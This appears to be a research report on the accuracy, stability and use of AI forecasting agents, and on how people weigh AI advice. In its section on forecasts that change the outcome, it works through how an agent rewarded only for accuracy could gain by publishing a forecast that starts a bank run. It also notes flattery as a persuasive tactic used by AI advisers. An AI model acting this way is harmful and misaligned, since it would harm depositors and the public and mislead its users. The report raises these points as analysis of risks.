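The five forecasts in Murphy's "Gulf of America" example had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, but Murphy chose that question to show how much runs can differ, and the usual variation is smaller. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5.4 five times on each of 50 Polymarket questions. The standard deviation averaged 4.1 points and was below ten points on about 95% of the questions. Averaging ten runs improved Alur and colleagues' Brier score by 0.0042, which suggests that their single runs typically differed from the long-run average by about seven points.

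Smaller models can be less stable. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model's forecasts moved by six points on average between two runs, and 12% of its predictions flipped, even though each forecast was the median of five samples.

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) found much greater stability. The researchers asked a model for three forecasts in each of 6,075 cases from a survey of finance executives, and about 96% of the variance lay between cases rather than between repeats. But the model had the same input each time, whereas a search agent may find different documents on each run. The percentage also depends on how much the cases differ, so it doesn't show how far a single forecast might move.

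Even a standard deviation of four points between runs can matter near a threshold. If an agent's runs average 17% with that standard deviation, about 23% of them will be above 20%. An official who wants the money for protection could run the agent four times and have a 64% chance of getting at least one forecast above the threshold. Averaging several runs makes this much less likely, if the official reports all of them.

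Murphy also tried moving the average towards 50% whenever the runs disagreed. This improved the scores on one set of questions but not on ForecastBench. The adjustment can push a 15% forecast past a user's 20% threshold for acting, even though it may look cautious.

Calibration can also change over months. According to *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), the vocabulary, topics and meaning of text shift over time, so older test samples predict a language model's future performance poorly. This result is about language-model tests in general, but forecasting agents also depend on current text. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) argues that the same version of a model may give systematically different answers to the same prompt at different times.

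An agent's value also depends on when the user asks. In Lee and colleagues' test, Claude's Brier score was 17% better than the market's just after a market opened and 83% worse just before it closed. They suggest that the price by then reflected much more information. No published study appears to have tracked the calibration of one unchanged forecasting agent for a year or more. Developers replace their agents so often that such a study would probably describe an agent no longer in use.

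### Longer reasoning and web search

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning for longer makes a model less overconfident. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how confident experts were in statements from climate reports. It was 6% overconfident without any reasoning and 21.3% overconfident with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens, roughly 300 words.

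*QuantSightBench* (2026) found nearly the opposite for numerical forecasts, in which a model gives a range that should contain the outcome. With more reasoning, the share of outcomes inside Claude Opus 4.5's ranges rose from about 65% to 73%, though its ranges were still too narrow overall. GPT-5.1 barely changed. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that the choice of model mattered more than the amount of reasoning. More reasoning sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, partly because some models skipped the harder questions when they reasoned less. Murphy's agent was about equally accurate with medium and high reasoning.

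Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. On 300 Kalshi questions, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had a calibration error of 0.395, against 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5. But this compares two different models, and the 0.395 is doubtful. GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once, although 60% of the questions resolved "no" and it answered 65% of them correctly. It must often have answered "no" and stated its confidence in that answer, which Nel then scored as the probability of "yes". Nel's finding that the five models were wrong 15–32% of the time when they were more than 90% confident doesn't depend on this scoring.

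Web search can make a model more confident in its mistakes. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a three-billion-parameter model factual questions under three conditions. On the questions it got wrong every time, its average confidence was 88% without search, 90% when they instructed it to search, and 95% after they trained it to search. The model seems to have treated finding documents as a sign that it had found the answer. On mathematics problems, however, training with a tool that runs code lowered confidence in wrong answers from 97% to 87%. Unlike a search engine, such a tool returns a definite result that can reveal a mistake.

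Search also raised the share of correct answers from 15.5% to 43.1%, so a user would still have been better off with it, but the remaining errors may be harder to notice. Xuan and colleagues then rewarded the model for both answering correctly and stating its confidence accurately, which cut its calibration error by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy.

Their model was very small by 2026 standards, and the questions were about known facts rather than future events. Karkar and Chopra tested forecasts and found no clear pattern. When they added news articles, GPT-5's calibration error fell in three topics and rose in the other three, and all six changes were small enough to be due to chance.

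### Checking a claimed risk of 1% or 2%

Decisions about disasters depend on low probability thresholds. If the loss is 100 times the cost of protection, protection is worthwhile when the risk is above 1%, so the decision-maker needs to know whether the risk is 0.5% or 2%. FutureSearch's forecasts never go below 3%, so they would all lead to protection and are useless for this decision.

Checking an agent that does give such numbers takes a great many resolved cases. Suppose an agent puts a risk at 1%, and a user wants to know whether it is actually 2%. In 100 cases, the user would expect one event if the risk is 1% and two if it is 2%. The chance of seeing no events is 37% if the risk is 1% and 13% if it is 2%, so seeing none would do little to show which figure is correct.

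In 1,000 cases, the user would expect ten events if the agent's claim of 1% is right and twenty if the true risk is 2%. The user could reasonably reject the claim if 16 or more events happened. This rule would reject the claim about 5% of the time when it is right, and fail to reject it about 15% of the time when the true risk is 2%. If the agent claims 2% and the true risk is 4%, about 500 cases give the same error rates. An organisation that asks its agent 50 such questions a year would need ten years to check the 2% claim and twenty to check the 1% claim.

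These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. A hundred banks over ten years provide 1,000 yearly forecasts of failure, but banks tend to fail together, so the evidence may be closer to a few financial crises than to 1,000 independent cases.

An agent can score well on benchmark questions about political violence without being able to recognise the start of a war. Some ForecastBench questions, for example, ask whether a measure of political violence will rise tenfold. Murphy's base rate for these questions is 0.00, so an agent that always answers zero scores almost perfectly on them.

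The available evidence suggests that low AI forecasts can be too low. In Nel's test, Claude Opus 4.5 gave 36 events an average chance of 5.4%, and seven of them (19%) happened. If the forecasts had been right, the chance of seven or more happening would have been below 1%. However, Claude worked from the question alone, and a current agent with search may do much better.

### The comparison with human experts

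One could object that this holds AI agents to a standard human experts don't have to meet. Most experts who advise on crises have no scored record of probability forecasts, so their calibration by topic is unknown. They might also give a different answer to the same question next week, and no one could check their estimates of 1% risks either.

The objection is largely right. A decision-maker needs to know whether the agent leads to better decisions than the available alternative. In the invented example, following the agent loses 500 million. Following an adviser who always recommends protection costs 1,000 million, so the agent is the better guide despite its error. An adviser who can tell a crisis from a routine event, and recommends protection only in crises, reduces the total to 370 million without stating any probabilities. A client can't know which kind of adviser they have hired without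 scoring the advisers.

A record also lets users correct for an agent's errors. Once they know that 46% of the crises given a 10% chance happened, they can treat the agent's 10% forecasts as useful warnings. They can't adjust an expert's "serious risk" in this way if nobody has counted how often serious risks came true.

This advantage applies only to the kinds of events in the agent's record. If its resolved questions are mostly about sports, share prices and scheduled votes, its forecasts about a bank run are as untested as the expert's. The expert may also know something about this particular bank that no search would find. An imperfectly calibrated agent is therefore probably a better guide than the expert on questions like those in its record, but the user has no data showing that this holds in an unfamiliar crisis.

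## Where do AI forecasts enter high-stakes decisions, and who checks them?

Governments and aid agencies seem to use AI forecasts mostly as one input for their analysts. In trading, an agent can act on its own forecast without human review. Little is public about who checks the forecasts in either setting, but the opportunity to check depends largely on how an organisation uses them. A forecast may be advice that a person reads together with its reasons before deciding, a default that the organisation follows unless someone objects, or a trigger that makes software place a trade or send an alert as soon as the number crosses a threshold.

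### Advice, default and trigger

One AI agent gave a 72% chance of a strike by Nigeria's university lecturers. An official who read this forecast as advice would see that it rested on a speech by the union's president, and might then look up the press conference and find that the union planned to meet again before deciding.

Suppose a catering firm cancels its campus orders whenever the forecast chance of a strike exceeds 50%, unless a manager objects. The agent's 72% forecast looks plausible, so the manager has no particular reason to open the sources. If the agent had a trading account, it might buy contracts on a strike at any price below 72 cents before anyone had seen the reasons behind the forecast.

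The chance of stopping a bad forecast is the product of three probabilities: that someone looks at it in time, that this person notices the error, and that they can still change the decision. Suppose that people who look notice 40% of serious errors and can always step in. If they look at every forecast used as advice, but at only one in five used as a default, the results for 100 bad forecasts are:

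| Use of the forecast | Forecasts someone looks at | Errors stopped before action |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 100 | 40 |
| Default | 20 | 8 |
| Trigger | 0 | 0 |

These figures are invented, and experiments on reliance give a better idea of how much people notice. Limiting what the agent may do can also stop some errors that no person sees. Xu and colleagues warn that broad permissions can turn a forecasting error into an unnecessary order or alert.

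Reading a model's stated reasons is an imperfect check, because those reasons may not have produced its forecast. Xu and colleagues cite a study of models' internal activity which found that many forecasts were largely settled before the model began to write its reasoning. A reader can still catch a false premise or a missing fact, but a persuasive explanation is not evidence that the probability is right.

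Human review also has drawbacks. Reviewers sometimes overrule a good forecast, and an alert that waits for approval may arrive too late. An automatic trigger can be the sensible choice for small, reversible actions.

Another argument for using forecasts as advice is that someone who asks a machine for a forecast misses the thinking, however good the result. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, compares this to having a machine write an essay. In a scenario exercise, experts and decision-makers work through what might happen together, and they may need that preparation when events take an unexpected turn.

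### RAND's forecast for Iran

In May 2026, during a truce between the United States and Iran, *The Economist* asked the American think tank RAND whether its new AI forecasting system predicted a popular uprising in Iran. The system, called Integrated Strategic Forecasting (ISF), gave a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. According to the magazine's article *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026), many experts would have given a lower figure.

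ISF had no access to classified intelligence, and no human vetted its inputs or output. Anthony Vassalo, RAND's head of prediction technology and a former senior US intelligence official, says such vetting is customary when a government agency commissions a forecast. He is still enthusiastic about the system and calls it "the better crystal ball".

This was a demonstration for a magazine, and there is no sign that any government acted on it. Readers got the number and the caveats but not the reasons, so they could not check the forecast themselves. A track record would not have helped them much either, because RAND had completed the system only in February, too recently for ISF to have a live record on questions with seven and a half months to run.

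A reviewer might have started with the base rate, as one forecaster did in an earlier discussion of Iran at Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks. The forecaster noticed that two colleagues with good judgment were at opposite extremes, so he or she checked how often regimes fall in the region. Counting Afghanistan, Syria, Iraq and arguably Lebanon over 25 years, the forecaster estimated a base rate of 2–4% a year.

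For the period that RAND's forecast covered, this comes to about 1.3–2.5%. A 20% forecast therefore implies that the situation in May made regime change roughly 8 to 16 times as likely as usual. A war in which the United States and Israel had killed the supreme leader might justify that, but a reviewer would have asked what evidence supported such a large increase.

Traders held a similar view. Polymarket's price implied a 19% chance on May 4, according to Improve the News' *Will the Islamic Republic of Iran Experience Regime Collapse by 2027?*, and 17% in mid-May. If ISF had read the market price, the agreement does not independently confirm its forecast. Fortune's *U.S. intel assessment* (2026) reported in March that U.S. intelligence considered regime change unlikely whether the war was short or long. An event with a 20% chance is also unlikely, so the assessment and the AI forecast may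 not have conflicted.

RAND also uses the system's name for a method that relies heavily on people. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman describe how subject experts, forecasters and policymakers develop scenarios, break them down into observable signals, and turn the signals into questions for a forecasting crowd. The team then adds the crowd's probabilities and reasoning to the scenarios, and revises the scenarios when an outcome is surprising. How the AI system relates to this method is unclear.

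RAND has also closed its Forecasting Initiative, in which 3,433 people made about 200,000 forecasts. RAND lists Vassalo as one of the initiative's directors. RAND has lost a source of human forecasts that it could have compared with the AI's, though the closure does not show that AI replaced the human forecasters.

The Islamic Republic has survived so far. Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded his late father as supreme leader on March 8, two months before the forecast, and a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI treats the succession as a sign that the regime was consolidating. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that the new leader's whereabouts were still unknown in July, when he did not send even a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. On December 4, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said the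 country was ready for dialogue. By then, mediation had largely stalled and attacks on Gulf shipping continued, according to Reuters' *Iranian president says Iran is ready for dialogue with US* (2026).

If the regime lasts until December 31, RAND's 20% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.04, and an expert's 5% forecast will score 0.0025. This would be only slight evidence that the expert was right, because survival is about 1.2 times as likely under the expert's figure (95%) as under RAND's (80%).

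A bigger problem for users is that the forecast goes out of date. Suppose someone accepted the 20% in May, assumed the risk was spread evenly over the period, and has since learned only that the regime survived. By early December, that person should put the remaining risk at between 2% and 3%. An organisation that still used the May forecast as its default would be planning for a risk about eight times too high.

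The question, at least as *The Economist* worded it, also left unclear whether a new supreme leader or a military takeover would count as replacing the regime. Polymarket's *Will the Iranian regime fall before 2027?* has a stricter rule, which requires a broad consensus of reporting that the core structures of the Islamic Republic, such as the supreme leader's office, have dissolved, become incapacitated or given way to a fundamentally different government.

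### Intelligence and policy work

Several governments and international bodies already use machine forecasts of conflict. Most of the systems *The Economist* describes are statistical models trained on past violence, rather than agents that search for evidence. One of them, CAST, predicts organised political violence up to six months ahead, and its users include UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry. CAST belongs to ACLED, a non-profit that pays about 150 researchers to record riots, attacks and battles. The UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted VIEWS, a system led from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. In Munich, the University of the German Armed Forces is building a "prediction hub" for Germany's defence ministry.

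There is little published evidence that these forecasts are accurate. CAST correctly predicted that the Brazilian state of Ceará would have two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023, but one exact match is weak evidence for a model that makes many forecasts. On April 1, 2026, the UN's migration agency forecast that fighting, drought or floods would force 304,362 people in Somalia to leave home within three months. On April 20, more than two months before the forecast period ended, one of the agency's own data scientists said the forecast might be only a few percent off.

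Corrado Scognamillo, who works in the UN Development Programme's crisis-risk unit, told *The Economist* that the team finds only three public models useful, including CAST and VIEWS, and only once a conflict is under way. Scognamillo considers all models unreliable at predicting new conflicts. *Promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting*, a 2024 commentary, advises that such models should mainly support analysts' thinking and help identify unexpected conflicts. Analysts have the most use for warnings of unexpected conflicts, but the models seem to be weakest at providing them.

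*AI For Strategic Warning* (April 2025), by the American technology-policy group SCSP, likewise found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Most of the improvement in forecasting agents came later, but the newer tournament results cover few outbreaks of war, so they do not overturn the finding.

Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that forecasting should complement American intelligence analysts' established methods, not replace them. One such method is red-team analysis, in which analysts argue from an adversary's point of view. The United Nations University's *From Black Box to Watchtower* warns that AI is already shaping how governments assess threats, often through systems that give probabilities without explanation. An analyst who receives only a probability can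 accept or reject it but cannot check the reasoning behind it.

Until recently, the usual complaint was that policymakers paid too little attention to forecasts. RAND's crowd forecasting programme grew out of INFER, which supported the US intelligence community, the Department of Defense and the State Department. Yet *Forecasting in Policymaking*, by fp21, a group that wants to reform American foreign policy, cites a study which found that the policy process essentially ignored the forecasts from two efforts, one of them a US intelligence tournament. AI makes forecasts much cheaper and faster, which removes some practical obstacles to using them. This does not establish that officials now rely on them too much, and public sources do not show how often an AI forecast has changed a government decision.

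### Trading

A trading agent can turn a probability directly into an order. Most of the financial agents that Xu and colleagues review have been tested only on historical prices, although one benchmark, Prediction Arena, puts real money at risk. Another, PolyBench, simulated trades on past order books from a prediction market. Many of the models lost money, and some remained highly confident while losing.

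Even correct probabilities do not guarantee a profit, because the result also depends on how much the agent bets. Suppose that contracts cost 50 cents and pay $1, and that an agent correctly gives each event a 60% chance. It makes 100 bets in a row and wins 60. If it stakes 20% of its money each time, a win multiplies its money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, so it ends with

1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5

times what it started with. If it stakes half its money each time, it ends with 1.5⁶⁰ × 0.5⁴⁰ ≈ 0.03 times the original sum, a loss of 97%. The forecasts are identical and have the same Brier score.

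Conversely, a poor forecaster may make money for a while through luck or a rising market. When a company claims that its agent trades profitably, outsiders can judge the claim only if the company also publishes the agent's forecasts, bet sizes, trading costs and losing periods. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting forecast accuracy and returns separately for this reason.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

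A forecast can make itself come true. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this year if its depositors stay calm. A widely trusted agent publishes a forecast of 99%, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the chance of failure rises to 99%. The bank then most likely fails, and the forecast looks very accurate.

A developer who rewards a forecasting agent only for accuracy, as measured by the Brier score, can end up rewarding it for starting a bank run. The expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the forecast, q is the true probability of a run, and lower scores are better. Forecasters normally can't control the second term, but a published forecast of a bank run can change q. Suppose a forecast of 5% leaves depositors calm and a forecast of 99% starts a run. Each forecast matches the true probability once published, so the first term is zero. The agent can then expect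 a score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for publishing 5%, but only 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for publishing 99%.

Other forecasts prompt actions that make them wrong. Scognamillo warns that predictions of unrest, justified or not, will tempt some regimes to crack down in advance. Suppose an agent gives a 70% chance of riots in a city, which is correct if the government does nothing. The government then sends in troops, and the chance falls to 10%. The forecast's expected Brier score is now (0.70 − 0.10)² + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%, although the forecast was accurate when the agent made it. A crackdown could also provoke the riots it was meant to prevent, and the same forecast would then look better than it deserved.

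In some cases, publishing a forecast changes the outcome so that no number can be right. If a government intervenes only when the forecast chance of riots is above 50%, and intervening cuts the actual chance from 70% to 10%, then any forecast of 50% or less will be too low and any higher forecast will be too high. The agent could instead give two conditional forecasts, 70% without intervention and 10% with it, but only one of them can be tested against what happens.

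Publishing less detail can reduce these effects. The UN's migration agency released its Somalia forecast with reduced geographical detail, which *The Economist* links to the danger that such forecasts draw unwelcome attention to vulnerable people. Harford argues more broadly that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz's point that the surest way to know where people will be tomorrow is to force them to go there. The concern that AI agents' forecasts change the outcomes they predict remains mostly theoretical. According to Xu and colleagues, existing evaluations have not established that this happens, partly because many of the tests replay past markets, which a new forecast cannot affect.

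### The record of harm

No publicly documented disaster appears to have been traced to an AI forecast that nobody reviewed. The argument for caution is based on experiments, losses in trading tests and analogy with other kinds of forecast. *The Economist* and Xu and colleagues both discuss possible failures, but neither cites such a disaster.

This is less reassuring than it may seem, because capable forecasting agents are new, intelligence agencies keep their assessments secret, and trading firms have little reason to explain their losses. A bad forecast is also hard to identify afterwards. If a ministry ignores a risk forecast at 10% and the event happens, the forecast may have been wrong or the ministry may have been unlucky, and other advice probably influenced the decision too.

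Human forecasts have a record of costly failure. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a British probation reform that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014, quickly and without a pilot. The ministry forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. It handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid the companies by results, although reoffending data take two years to arrive and cannot be attributed to a particular company. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but offences per reoffender rose by 22%. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

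The analogy is loose because no AI was involved and the payment scheme was probably more to blame than the forecast. It applies most closely to long-range AI forecasts, where an organisation may also spend the money years before anyone can compare the prediction with the result. Gilbert argues that people who worked in probation could have explained the problem beforehand. Probation staff did object, but the ministry went ahead.

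## Do people give AI forecasts too much weight?

People give some AI forecasts too much weight and others too little, and experiments suggest that they struggle to tell which forecasts deserve more weight. Few of these experiments asked about real future events, so some of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as reasoning puzzles and questions about films. The experiments that did ask about future events mostly used weaker models than the leading agents of late 2026.

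### What is the right weight?

Over-reliance means giving a forecast more weight than its accuracy and independence justify, so one needs to know the right weight before calling another too high. Suppose that a person and an agent both estimate the probability of an event. Their errors, meaning the gaps between their estimates and the true probability, average zero over many questions and are independent of each other. The person's final forecast gives a weight of w to the agent's number and 1 − w to their own. The variance of the final forecast's error is then

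w²A + (1 − w)²H

where A is the variance of the agent's errors and H is the variance of the person's. This is smallest when

w = H / (H + A)

If a person's forecasts are typically off by 20 percentage points and an agent's by 14, their error variances are about 0.04 and 0.02, and the best weight on the agent's forecast is 0.04 / 0.06, or two thirds.

| Weight on the agent | Variance of the final error |
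|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 0.0400 |
| One third | 0.0200 |
| Two thirds | 0.0133 |
| 1 (copy it) | 0.0200 |

Copying the agent is no better than giving it a weight of one third. The person is the weaker forecaster here, but leaving out their estimate still makes the variance 50% larger than it needs to be.

Forecasters with equal expected Brier scores on the same questions have equal error variances, so the best weight for each under the formula is one half. A superforecaster should therefore move halfway towards the forecast of an equally accurate agent, and a less accurate person should move further.

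An agent with a consistent bias should get less weight. If its forecasts for some kind of event are ten percentage points too high, the squared bias of 0.01 is added to its variance, and its best weight in the example falls from 67% to 57%.

The person and the agent may also make the same mistakes because they have read the same reports. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the agent rises to 82%. The person's forecast then adds little, because combining the two lowers the variance only from the agent's own 0.020 to 0.019.

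*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models advice-taking with the same rule, except that people use the accuracy they believe each source has. Someone who thinks the agent's variance is 0.01 when it is really 0.02 gives it a weight of 80%. In this model, over-reliance comes from a mistaken belief about accuracy, and a small mistake adds little error. Here, the final variance rises only from 0.0133 to 0.0144.

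### Measuring how far people move

Researchers usually measure reliance by the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 20%, receives advice of 60% and settles on 50% has moved 30 of a possible 40 points, so they gave the advice a weight of 0.75. The best weight in the example above was two thirds, which would have led to about 47%. This person therefore relied on the advice slightly too much. If the adviser were less accurate, a weight of 0.75 could be far too high.

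When answers are categories rather than numbers, researchers often use the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to match the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes appropriate reliance as following helpful advice and rejecting unhelpful advice, so a high average on either measure does not by itself show over-reliance.

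Measuring the weight of advice also requires people to make their own estimate first. Many users of forecasting agents probably ask for a forecast before making their own, so laboratory results may understate how readily they adopt the agent's.

Sixty-nine people played Liu and Sinchaisri's City Manager Game as part of a university course, forecasting quantities such as the number of applications to a municipal grant programme. They made a first forecast, saw numerical advice and then made a final forecast. The researchers had set all the advice in advance, but labelled each piece as coming from the city's own AI system ("enterprise AI"), an outside AI assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert.

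| Source of advice | Fitted weight | 95% interval | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.42–0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36–0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37–0.71 | 0.44 |

There is no good evidence here that people trusted AI more than an expert. The fitted weights seem to favour enterprise AI, but the intervals overlap widely and the simple averages have the opposite order. Rounds count more towards the fitted weights when the advice was far from the first forecast, so the fact that these weights are higher than the simple averages suggests that people moved a larger share of the way towards distant advice.

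When participants saw advice from both AI sources, they kept about 35% of the weight on their own forecast. Across the eight rounds that tested these combinations of advice, the average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6 on tasks with answers between 0 and 1,000. The advice helped participants, and these results do not show that they relied on it too much.

Many participants went without advice when there was a small obstacle to getting it. In some rounds, they had to type a code within ten seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation. They saw it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 30% of rounds with a ten-character code. Some tried and ran out of time, but 20 of the 69 participants did not see the advice in any of the ten rounds that required a code.

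Other advisers who expect a client to consult an AI have a reason to give numbers they do not believe, since doing so could offset the AI's errors. Suppose the right answer is 500 and the client's AI estimates 600. A consultant who knows both figures can recommend 400, so that a client who averages the consultant's number with the AI's arrives at 500. When Liu and Sinchaisri offset the personal AI's errors in this way, the average final error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 for ordinary advice, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also knew the right answers, which a real consultant wouldn't.

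### Forecasting with a chatbot

In the largest of the forecasting experiments, even a deliberately biased assistant improved people's forecasts. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities more than five weeks ahead, including the dollar–rouble exchange rate and the number of migrants who would cross the Mediterranean to Europe in December. One group could consult OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Another could consult the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

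The superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 24% compared with the control group and the overconfident one by 28%, a difference that was not statistically significant. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected this result. Some people seem to have confused computing power with the price of a bitcoin, and users of the overconfident assistant gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers decided to exclude it only after seeing the data, so these figures are less reliable.

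When asked directly, the overconfident assistant overestimated the number of migrants by 471% and the number of AI papers that month by 322%. Even so, its users did no worse than the control group on either question. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think more carefully. Alternatively, unaided guesses about such unfamiliar quantities may be so poor that almost any estimate helps. The gains were about the same for more and less skilled forecasters.

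The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it does not show that people forecast better with AI than without it. It also measured how accurate people's forecasts were, not how much weight they gave the AI's advice, so some users may still have relied too much on the overconfident assistant. A user can give bad advice too much weight and still forecast more accurately than with no advice.

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives, in which those who consulted ChatGPT made worse forecasts than those who consulted their peers. This is consistent with Schoenegger and colleagues' findings, since a good chatbot may be more useful than a weak one but less useful than a discussion with colleagues. The gap may reflect the benefit of the discussion as much as any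 harm from ChatGPT.

The most dramatic differences come from a small pilot study. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, put 78 people into teams of three to forecast Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Each person gave their own forecasts. Twelve teams worked without AI, and fourteen had one of four language models. Ming then sorted the AI users into three groups by how they had worked:

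| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| "Automators", who adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own | 24 | 0.104 |
| "Validators", who used the model to check a guess they already had | 9 | 0.317 |
| "Cyborgs", who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |

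The 42 AI users had an average score of about 0.136, only slightly better than people without AI and far worse than the models alone. Most of them would have done better by copying the model's answers exactly. Even the automators scored worse than the models, so they must have changed some answers for the worse or got worse answers to begin with.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much weight people should have given the models. If Polymarket's prices were the true probabilities, the events' own uncertainty would account for 0.035 of each score. That leaves an error variance of 0.112 for people without AI and 0.020 for the models. If the errors were also independent, the best weight on a model would be 0.112 / 0.132, or about 85%. By this standard, people typically relied too little on the AI's numbers.

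The validators did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Ming attributes this to validators using the model to reinforce their guesses rather than challenge them. If so, the model could have made them overconfident even if they relied little on its own forecast.

These results need a large replication before anyone relies on them. Two of the groups had only nine people, and teammates worked together, so their forecasts were not independent. Ming did not assign the working styles. The cyborgs scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have forecast well anyway. Their average score was slightly worse than the market's, although the paper describes them as matching or beating it.

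The data may also have problems. Ming excluded one participant for a Brier score of −0.005, which is impossible because a Brier score is an average of squared errors. The scores of people without AI are surprisingly uniform (95% interval 0.144–0.150), given that each team answered only ten randomly drawn questions.

### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. When the machine is usually right, this bias is hard to identify because following the machine is sensible. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, avoided this problem by choosing questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*,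 and could always decline to answer.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, access to AI lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average self-reported confidence from 29.6 to 75.9.

Financial incentives helped only a little. When participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, those with AI advice answered 17% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% for those without it. In a later experiment, the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question. Those with AI advice declined to answer 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for those without it. The effect was about as strong when the advice appeared automatically.

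These experiments show that having an answer available can stop people from admitting they don't know. The researchers chose questions on which the AI failed, so the results do not show that AI makes people less accurate in general. Forecasts may have a similar effect, in that a decision-maker who might have concluded that nobody can predict an event could instead accept an agent's forecast of 30%. No experiment appears to have tested this.

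People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out quickly that it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI that always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned whether to trust the AI.

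Participants generally trusted the AI from the start and relied on it less only after seeing it make mistakes. In one experiment that gave feedback, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

Users get much weaker feedback from forecasts than from these puzzles. Outcomes arrive weeks or years later, and it takes many of them to show that an agent's probabilities are wrong. In the experiment, each piece of advice was either right or wrong, but people still needed someone to tell them the correct answers.

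Crises may make people more receptive to AI and make its predictions less accurate. *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, a summary by the French business school IESEG of a three-part investigation from 2026, suggests that AI influences people more in rare circumstances, when its predictions are also more likely to be wrong.

### Fluent reasons, source lists and exact percentages

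People are more likely to follow an AI when it gives reasons. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations increased reliance on AI systems, including language models, while expressions of uncertainty reduced it. One of the studies it cites found that people responded more to the consistency of a model's answers than to their correctness. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI was much more persuasive than its answer alone, and that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success.

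People can reasonably rely more on a forecast when the reasons given for it are good, but a well-written argument for a wrong forecast may be just as persuasive. The Nigerian strike forecast, for example, rested on a quotation that looks like strong evidence when read out of context.

No published experiment appears to have measured how the length of a source list affects the weight people give a forecast. A long list, such as the 212 sources behind the forecast on colds, may make the research look thorough even if many of the pages repeat the same few reports. It could also lower a sceptical reader's trust if they open some of the sources and find a mistake. Researchers could test this by attaching source lists of different lengths to the same forecast and measuring the weight of advice.

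There is good evidence on how exact percentages affect the accuracy of forecasts, but little on how they affect people's trust in them. Friedman, Baker and colleagues analysed 888,328 human forecasts from a geopolitical tournament in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. Replacing exact percentages with coarse categories, like the verbal ones used by intelligence analysts, consistently made the forecasts less accurate. If the exact forecasts were right, rounding them to the nearest ten percentage points would worsen the Brier score by only about 0.0008 on average. Rounding matters more for rare disasters, where it could turn a 4% chance into zero.

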